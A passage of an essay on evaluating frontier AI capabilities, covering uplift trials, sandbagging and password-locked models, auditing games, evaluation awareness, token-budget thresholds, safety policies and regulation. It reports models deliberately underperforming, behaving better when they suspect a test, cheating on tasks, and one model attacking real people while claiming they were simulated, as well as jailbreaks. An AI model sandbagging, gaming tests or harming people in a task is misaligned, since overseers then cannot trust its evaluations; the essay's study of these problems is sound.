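Researchers also can't hide from participants whether they have AI, and people who expect it to help may try harder. It is also difficult to keep the group without AI from using it. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted occasionally using AI tools, though excluding them didn't change the conclusions. In the computer study, participants without AI had to avoid the AI summaries in Google's search results. A few participants also found some of the benchmark questions posted in full online, so leaked answers can affect studies with people as well as automated tests.

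Participants may not behave like the people a risk assessment is about. Most of those who answered the written questions were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good results, so they had little reason to cheat but also less reason to persist than someone determined to cause harm. An average over ordinary volunteers may also reveal little about the few people who are exceptionally good at getting help from a model.

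Researchers who study work have to decide what counts as a gain. METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI and tried to separate speed (how much less time their tasks took) from value (how much more useful their work was to them, their team or their managers). The two can differ widely. Someone who uses AI to finish ten minor reports in the time one used to take is ten times as fast, but the employer may have needed only one.

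Finally, models change faster than researchers can run trials. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out six months later. If time horizons on software tasks had been doubling every 3.6 months, they would have roughly tripled over that period. That doesn't mean newer models were three times as useful in a laboratory, where progress may be slower. But anyone who cites the 5.2% completion rate as evidence about a model released in late 2026 is assuming that more than a year of progress made no difference to novices.

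## Whether a test can be trusted when a model may hold back

Better prompts, longer runs and repeated attempts bring out more of a model's ability only if the model is trying. *Sandbagging* is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. A sandbagging model's score can stay flat however hard the testers work, and they might conclude that they have reached the limit of its ability. This makes it harder to know whether any amount of elicitation can establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

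### Ordinary underperformance

Most underperformance has more ordinary causes. A model may refuse the task, as AISI's B4 often did, or get a poor prompt. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Models can also do worse by imitating people. According to Redwood Research, AI agents working on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so an agent that copied the experts' habits might do worse.

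Developers can avoid most refusals by testing a version of the model that they have trained to comply with every request. This works because refusals occur on many kinds of task, so the training is likely to include some of those tasks. A model that held back on only a few important tasks might still do so after the same training.

There is little evidence so far that models sandbag without being prompted. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of the AI Security Institute's trends report, says that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted, but that the institute had no evidence of them trying to do so spontaneously. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, cite a 2024 experiment in which models deliberately underperformed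 without being explicitly told to, though only in situations that researchers had set up. Testers are not good at recognising sandbagging, which makes the lack of other cases less reassuring.

### Abilities hidden behind a password

Testers can't tell how much hidden ability they miss in an ordinary model, because they don't know how much it has. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by training a model to hide its ability on purpose. It gave strong answers when a prompt contained a password and imitated a much weaker model when it didn't. Its score with the password showed how much ability there was to recover, and the experimenters then tried to recover it without the password.

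For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a model can learn little from a one-letter answer. Fine-tuning on one kind of problem could also unlock ability on other kinds, even some with a different password. Poor demonstrations worked less well, and locked models fine-tuned on demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, outperformed Llama 7B but didn't recover their full ability.

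In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with two other elicitation methods, prompting and *activation steering*, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. They used password-locked models and models they had made harder to unlock by adapting circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts the internal activity behind a chosen kind of answer.

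On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the actual ability of both types of model, while steering failed. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken models' ability. Combining techniques seemed to help, but Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever testers can use it.

Fine-tuning probably did best because it changes the weights that keep the ability hidden, using each demonstration to determine the direction of the change. Prompting leaves the weights alone, so the tester has to find an input that happens to bring the ability out. An outside evaluator limited to prompts might therefore have reported that a circuit-broken model was a poor programmer.

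### Testers who didn't know which models were locked

In both experiments, the researchers knew that their models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, run by the AI Security Institute with FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which would underperform unless given a password. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify them using transcripts, prompts and *probes*, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity.

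The second team classified one of the five models correctly. It was confident that only one of them should be deployed, and that model was a sandbagger. It also suspected all three harmless models. One of these was a copy of the weak model the team had received as a trustworthy reference, plus extra layers that did nothing. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two of the five correctly.

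Under the harsh scoring rules, the team got credit only if it was at least 90% sure that a sandbagger was sandbagging and no more than 50% sure that a harmless model was. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its confidence to meet these rules. Five models are also too few to show much about how often testers would be wrong in general. But the result shows that careful people can read a sandbagger's transcripts for weeks and find nothing suspicious.

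Removing the sandbagging was easier than detecting it. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration from a test fully restored the locked models' performance on that test. The team ran out of time to try this on the tests where the second sandbagger was underperforming. Training the models not to refuse didn't help.

The same fine-tuning raised a harmless model's score by 10 percentage points on a set of difficult science questions, so a large gain doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. The cause of the lower score matters little to evaluators measuring capability, who need the higher score either way, but it matters more to a developer deciding whether to trust the model with other work.

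### How closely a locked model resembles a real sandbagger

Taylor and colleagues warn that it may be easier to elicit hidden abilities from password-locked models than from real sandbaggers. Their models had learned to imitate a weaker model, apparently without a goal behind it. A model that held back for a reason might adapt when testers tried to draw out its abilities. But it might also have to work out when and how to hold back, and testers could find signs of this in its written reasoning. A locked model doesn't need to do that reasoning, which makes it harder to catch.

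Researchers can use these experiments to check whether fine-tuning restores the score that a password produces, but not whether it would reveal an ability that nobody knows how to bring out.

Niyigaba and colleagues studied sandbagging in four models without retraining them. They gave each model the same 400 multiple-choice questions twice, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly. They then measured how closely the activity of attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between words, rose and fell together. The activity of heads in the same group rose and fell together less closely during sandbagging, for all four models and with all four ways of forming the groups.

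Switching off the heads that changed most recovered some of the lost performance and lowered accuracy under the honest instructions by at most 1.25 points. This is promising because the effect appeared in quite different models. But Niyigaba and colleagues found those heads by comparing answers they knew were honest with answers they knew were sandbagged, and testers who suspect a new model of sandbagging don't have answers labelled this way.

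### What an upper limit requires

In the Redwood Research essay *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Clymer sets out what testers would have to show before treating a score as an upper limit. Clymer distinguishes two limits that need different evidence. The first is on what people could get a model to do by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. The second is on what the model itself might do in real use, if something there triggers behaviour that the test didn't.

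Testers have to be better at elicitation than the people whose use of a model they want to set a limit on. Clymer gives the example of 100 full-time contractors who stand in for terrorists working alone. The contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than such terrorists, so if they can't get a dangerous result from the model, the terrorists probably can't either. But testers have to repeat the work as scaffolds and training methods improve.

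The test also has to be hard enough. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. METR couldn't get one, and said it would need more hard tasks. It still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks, but it didn't base that judgement on the scores alone.

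When a model may be holding back, or sandbagging, Clymer says testers can show either that sandbagging is unlikely or that they have trained it away. A bigger team doesn't solve this problem.

Sandbagging is unlikely if the model can't work out how to do it, its scores follow the trend of earlier models, and it doesn't fail easy questions while solving hard ones. Clymer thought that models at the time could barely do the reasoning required. That argument is weaker for models that often consider whether they are being tested. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists among its limitations that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

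If testers can't rule out sandbagging, they can fine-tune the model on one set of tasks and measure it on another. The result is an upper limit only if three things are true.

First, the test can be trusted only if a model that holds back on it also holds back on the training tasks, because training can't correct behaviour that never appears. Suppose testers have ten dangerous tasks and randomly pick five for training, leaving the other five for the test. If the model holds back on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set, in which case the model never holds back during training.

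In the auditing game, one of the two sandbagging models underperformed only on hacking exercises, and training it on other kinds of task didn't improve its hacking. The testers took this as evidence against sandbagging and lowered their estimate that the model was doing it from 93% to 49%. A single hacking demonstration would have raised its score by about 36 points.

But the password raised that model's hacking score by only 13 points, so the training did more than undo the sandbagging. Training on tasks too similar to the test can also make a score meaningless. In the game's tic-tac-toe test, the opponent always responded the same way, so a model could win every time by repeating the moves in one demonstration. Most models scored nearly 100% after this training, but that score doesn't measure how well they could play against other opponents.

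Second, the training must penalise underperformance. If the demonstrations come from people less capable than the model, training pushes it towards their level instead of its own. Human graders cause a similar problem if they can't tell a model's best work from merely good work. They can take a week to judge what an agent did in five minutes, but even that may not be enough once models are far more capable than they are. A program that measures how fast code runs avoids this problem, so an upper limit on a model's ability is easier to defend for speeding up code than for research judgment.

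Third, the training must remove the underperformance that it penalises. Clymer thinks it often will, since "do not sandbag" is a simple rule and a few examples are enough to train away refusals. But rare sandbagging may survive, and the tasks it affects might be the dangerous ones. If a model holds back on 2 of 1,000 training tasks that it could have solved, its average score falls by only 0.2 points, which gives the training little to correct.

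Training may also fail to bring out some abilities. For example, a model might be able to learn on the job over a month, even though its developer has no practical way to train it on month-long tasks. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, also can't strengthen a method that the model never tries. Clymer thinks people could often fix this by telling the model which method to use. Researchers have also trained experimental models to resist further training meant to draw out their abilities.

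I think elicitation can support an upper limit on a model's ability, but that limit is only as reliable as the evidence for the three claims, and a score doesn't test any of them. The claims are most plausible when testers can fine-tune the model on good demonstrations of the task they are worried about. They are least plausible for abilities that exceed those of the people writing the demonstrations, where Greenblatt and colleagues also expect fine-tuning to be unreliable.

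### Models that suspect a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test. A model that recognises a test could hold back or behave better than it would in real use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

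The 96% doesn't show whether or how often the model changed its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that a model can internally distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it, and that neither that internal signal nor an explicit mention of being tested reliably predicts how much its answers will change.

Anthropic uses a stricter measure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of being tested appears to have shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. This figure doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives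 little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size.

To see why the effect matters, let b be the rate of bad behaviour when a model suspects a test and c the rate when it doesn't. If the model suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the measured rate will be

0.96 × b + 0.04 × c.

A model might behave badly 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in about 96% of test cases, the measured rate of bad behavior will be about 1.8%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real use, it will behave badly there about 18% of the time. But if the model behaved badly equally often whether or not it suspected a test, the measured rate would be correct however often it was suspicious.

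Testers can't estimate c well from only the 4% of runs without suspicion. A set of 500 runs would include only about 20 of these, and they might involve different kinds of task from the rest. Testers would do better to run the same tasks with and without a cue that the model is being tested, assigning the cue at random.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice ran a small experiment in which models had an opportunity to cheat on a task. Some prompts began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

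This is good evidence that the line changed Fable 5.2's behaviour on that task. But peralice calls the work tentative, and chose the line because it seemed the most telling of several changes tried earlier. Fable 5.2 may also have suspected a test in some runs without the line. If so, the 34% could be lower than the rate at which it cheats when it doesn't suspect a test.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how OpenAI's agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real use. All six models did worse in the tests. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

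When Hsu and Arnesen told agents only that they were being evaluated, success rates didn't change significantly. Telling agents the test's real purpose shifted the rates substantially, and telling them a false purpose shifted the rates substantially in the opposite direction. So an agent's guess about what testers want may matter more than its knowledge that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier research that also found effects in both directions, depending on the model.

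Developers have responded by relying less on fixed tests alone. OpenAI has started to directly track the gap between tests and real use. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), the company also monitors models during training and deployment, simulates deployment, and has auditors search for failures. Anthropic tells its models that they may say so when they suspect they are being tested, but should behave as if the consequences could be real.

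Developers and outside testers can still interpret the same results differently. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in tests. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have been more aware of being tested. If the improvement disappeared when they had no reason to suspect a test, awareness would be the more likely explanation.

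A model may also be wrong about being in a test. During an AISI hacking evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack (an attack through software the victims rely on) against real people unconnected to the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

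Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when a model suspects it is being tested, because the model might still behave badly in real use.

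## What release decisions and rules can rest on evaluation results

A developer has to make release decisions using scores that may be too low, too high or distorted because the model responds to signs that it is being tested. An imperfect score can still be enough to decide on if no plausible error in it would change the decision. That depends on how close the score is to a dangerous level and on what attackers could do with the model that the testers didn't try.

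### One model and a 20% threshold

In AISI's illustration, a hacking model scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might score 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each doubling of tokens. Suppose its developer has promised to add safeguards before releasing any model that succeeds at least 20% of the time. This model would reach 20% at about 14 million tokens.

| Token budget | Success rate | Decision at a 20% threshold | Decision with a 10-point margin |
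|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | Release | Release |
| 5 million | 12% | Release | Add safeguards |
| 10 million | 17.5% | Release | Add safeguards |
| 14 million | 20% | Add safeguards | Add safeguards |
| 50 million | 30% | Add safeguards | Add safeguards |

Every row describes the same model, so a developer that tested it only at 2 million tokens would release it without safeguards and think it had kept its promise. Even 50 million tokens may be too few for the newest models, since AISI has found higher scores with budgets above 100 million.

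The last column applies a *safety margin*, so that the developer acts at 10% instead of 20%. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, want thresholds to include such margins because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. Here a 10-point margin works if the test allows 5 or 10 million tokens, but not if it allows only 2 million. The margin needed depends on how much more the attacker can spend than the tester did:

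margin = d × log₂(B_attacker / B_test),

where d is the gain per doubling and the Bs are token budgets. Against an attacker with 50 million tokens, a tester with 10 million needs a margin of 12.5 points and should act at 7.5%. A tester with 2 million needs a margin of 25 points, which is more than the threshold itself, so even a score of zero wouldn't clear the model. That is too strict for a model that can't do the work at all and would still score zero at 50 million tokens. But the tester can find that out only by running the longer test.

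The gain per doubling also differs between models, and newer models often gain more. If the gain, d, were 7 points instead of 5.4, the tester with 10 million tokens would have to act at about 4%. So a margin that was large enough for an older model may be too small for a newer one.

Chance also affects scores, and AISI warns that it ran too few attempts to estimate true success rates precisely. If a model succeeds in 35 of 200 independent attempts, its score is 17.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 23%. If the threshold falls within that range, the developer can't tell from those attempts whether the model is above or below it.

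Attackers differ in how much they can spend. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, so almost anyone with a single target could afford one. Someone with $10,000 who wants to attack 10,000 targets has only $1 for each. At that price, $1 buys 5 million tokens, which gives a success rate of about 12%, well below the 20% threshold. But AISI points out that more people can afford larger token budgets as tokens get cheaper. Once the price falls by a factor of about 2.8, $1 will buy the 14 million tokens needed to reach the threshold.

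If real targets were as easy as the test, a 12% success rate across 10,000 of them would mean about 1,200 break-ins. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of breaking into a single target. With five independent attempts of 2 million tokens each, the chance of at least one success is 23%. A 20% threshold therefore means little until the developer states the token budget, the number of attempts and the kind of attacker it assumes.

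### Which evidence suits which claim

A short benchmark run is enough to decide which models need longer tests, or to make a first comparison between a new model and an older one. Relying on it for more than that is risky, even when tokens aren't the problem. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on its o3 model. On a version of a virology test in which the model had to choose one answer, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The first result alone would have suggested that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

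To argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a developer needs people at least as capable as the expected attackers to fully elicit the model's abilities, and some reason to think that the model isn't sandbagging. This work is expensive, and if it shows that the model has the ability, it can't support a release. A developer with no other evidence would then have to withhold the model, however good its safeguards were.

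Expert red teaming can show whether those safeguards are good enough. Stelling and colleagues describe an if-then rule that combines the two kinds of evidence by pairing a measure of risk with a measure of control. For the hacking model, the rule might be that if the model succeeds at least 20% of the time with 50 million tokens, its safeguards must keep experts from finding a universal jailbreak in 40 hours of work. If they can't, the developer should pause. The developer also has to justify the 40 hours by explaining how an attacker could cause harm and why that much resistance would keep the risk acceptable.

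Red teaming alone doesn't show how much a successful jailbreak would help someone, which is what many company thresholds concern. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry covers models that would help novices create known threats meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 did. An uplift study measures this help directly, while benchmarks provide only indirect evidence of it. But a small uplift study can be falsely reassuring. The laboratory trial of biology novices could have been, because it found no significant benefit on its main measure but couldn't rule out a large one.

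Monitoring after release can catch what tests missed, such as a new jailbreak or scaffold. But by then someone may already have used it to cause harm, and developers can't monitor or recall a model that people have downloaded. Developers also need to monitor models they use internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the finished model couldn't have caught the attack on Hugging Face in July, because the attack arose much earlier in development.

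### The cost of overstating danger

Extra caution has drawbacks when the evidence of danger is weak. Riegler and colleagues recount that in June 2026, a US export-control directive suspended foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to comply. The government lifted the directive on June 30, about three weeks after suspending access, once researchers at CAISI had tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong".

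Anthropic understood the cause to be a jailbreak that essentially asked a model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws were fairly simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. This account comes from a company whose products the government had just restricted, and nobody had an agreed way to check it, because there was no common measure of how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do.

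Anthropic has since proposed one, a scale from 0 to 4 for jailbreaks used in hacking. A jailbreak scores 0 if a public tool can produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time without extra expert help. If everyone had accepted that rule in June, CAISI could have settled the dispute with an experiment.

An experiment by Riegler and colleagues shows how a grader could cause a similar mistake. They sent 225 automated attacks to each of two older models. For Claude Sonnet 4, a language-model grader counted 40% as successful, but a human reviewer read all 90 of those responses and found no usable harmful instructions. For GPT-4o, the grader counted 60.9% and the reviewer confirmed 45.8%. A regulator that restricted any model above 20% on the grader's count would have restricted both, although the reviewer found that only one had given the attackers anything they could use. The zero for Claude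 is uncertain because one person judged each response once and kept no record of the individual decisions. Three other automated graders still put Claude's rate far below 40%, at between 1.9% and 11.6%.

A score can also be correct for a whole system but wrong for the model inside it. The same team gave a very small model, with 1.2 billion parameters, some code containing nine planted weaknesses. With a full set of hand-built tools, the system found all nine. Without the tools, the model couldn't trigger any of them, although it pointed to the right line of code for two. Restricting access to the model would have achieved little, because most of the ability came from the tools.

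### What developers promise and disclose

The December 2025 edition of METR's comparison of safety policies covers twelve developers. Nine of the policies set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and nine include conditions for halting a release. Seven express an intention to test in a way that doesn't underestimate the model's full abilities, while those of Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA don't. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely much more heavily on numerical benchmarks than most developers do. So the two policies under which a low score would count most towards clearing a model for release include no commitment to elicit its best performance.

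SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, found that the same twelve companies had few procedures for carrying out their intentions. Stelling and colleagues scored the companies on 65 criteria adapted partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices found across the group would have scored only 54%.

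Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and phrases such as "may consider" left important decisions open. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors. If each can relax its safeguards because another has, standards can fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments.

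These scores rate documents rather than conduct. A company may test more carefully than its policy requires, but outsiders can't hold it to a practice it hasn't written down. The scores also depend on the raters' judgement, and standards from nuclear power may be too demanding for a field this young.

Reports on individual models should fill some of these gaps. Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025, on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against STREAM, a standard for reporting biology and chemistry tests. They chose these three partly because they were among the most detailed reports at the time. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were at least partly met by one or more of the reports, but none met the other seven. No report gave full details of how the developer had elicited the model's abilities, or stated concretely what result would have proved its conclusion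 wrong.

Both omissions would matter for the hacking model. A reader who saw "5%" without the token budget couldn't tell that a longer run might cross the threshold. If the developer had written beforehand that 20% at 50 million tokens would overturn its conclusion, an outside laboratory could run that test to find out whether the conclusion holds. All three reports predate STREAM, so we can't tell from them whether developers have followed it since. Developers could easily fill some of the gaps, since each report contained useful details that the others left out. For example, Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest.

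### What the law requires now

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the makers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and signing the code of practice is one way to demonstrate compliance. In the passage that METR quotes, the code requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. For the hacking model, a useful tier would have to specify the token budget as well as the 20% threshold, since the model is below that threshold at 2 million tokens and above it at 50 million. The code also calls for independent outside assessment, except for models comparable to one already shown to be safe.

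According to Riegler and colleagues, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026 by demanding information, evaluating a model itself and, if necessary, restricting the model's availability.

California's Senate Bill 53 relies more on disclosure. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The passage on thresholds lets the developer choose them. A developer that chose a threshold of 20% at 2 million tokens could therefore release the hacking model and still be following its framework.

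Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it isn't clear what would count as a violation. These fines may discourage developers from being as precise as outsiders need, because it is easier to show that a company broke a promise about 50 million tokens than a promise to test "as appropriate".

### Who should do the testing

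Outside testers have mostly worked through the same kind of interface that customers use, shortly before release. This makes it difficult to elicit everything a model can do, because fine-tuning is often the best method and may require access to the model's weights. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, proposes giving independent evaluators much the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees have. The evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter.

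Some companies have begun to do this voluntarily. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged two months earlier.

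Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants Congress to make outside scrutiny compulsory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and wider control over the pace of development. He opposes a general pause. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, add that the government could have the power to block training or releases, and that a new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to develop the next one.

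David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the largest companies would get rules that they can afford to follow and startups can't. He argues that a big laboratory can spread the fixed cost of testing over one family of models, but that testing would be unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses use.

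The arithmetic partly supports Sacks. If thorough testing cost $2 million per model, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.4% of it to test one model, and a startup with $5 million would spend 40%. But a law can exempt small companies, and a framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would exempt this startup. It would require developers to test their most capable models, engage external evaluators and disclose the results. According to Quartz (2026), it would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending.

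An exemption by size would cover small models that people can download and strip of their safeguards, which VandeHei and Allen note are a worry for safety advocates. It would also cover the small model with hand-built tools around it. Riegler and colleagues would make whoever builds such a system responsible for assessing it, a role that EU law doesn't clearly cover. The right thing would then be tested, the model together with its tools, but this would also bring back the burden on small firms that Sacks objects to.

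The companies' proposals are vaguest about measurement. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's suggested rules and found that they covered how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how anyone would measure risk, define thresholds or choose assessors. If a law requires outside testing but doesn't address elicitation, an independent tester could still give the hacking model a score of 5%. Because a fixed token budget would soon go out of date, the law could instead require testers to keep raising the budget until the score levels off or the cost exceeds what plausible attackers could pay.

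According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress now has three serious bills to consider. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations to verify safety. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use or release.

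The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months. If time horizons on software tasks kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold before the new testing rules applied.
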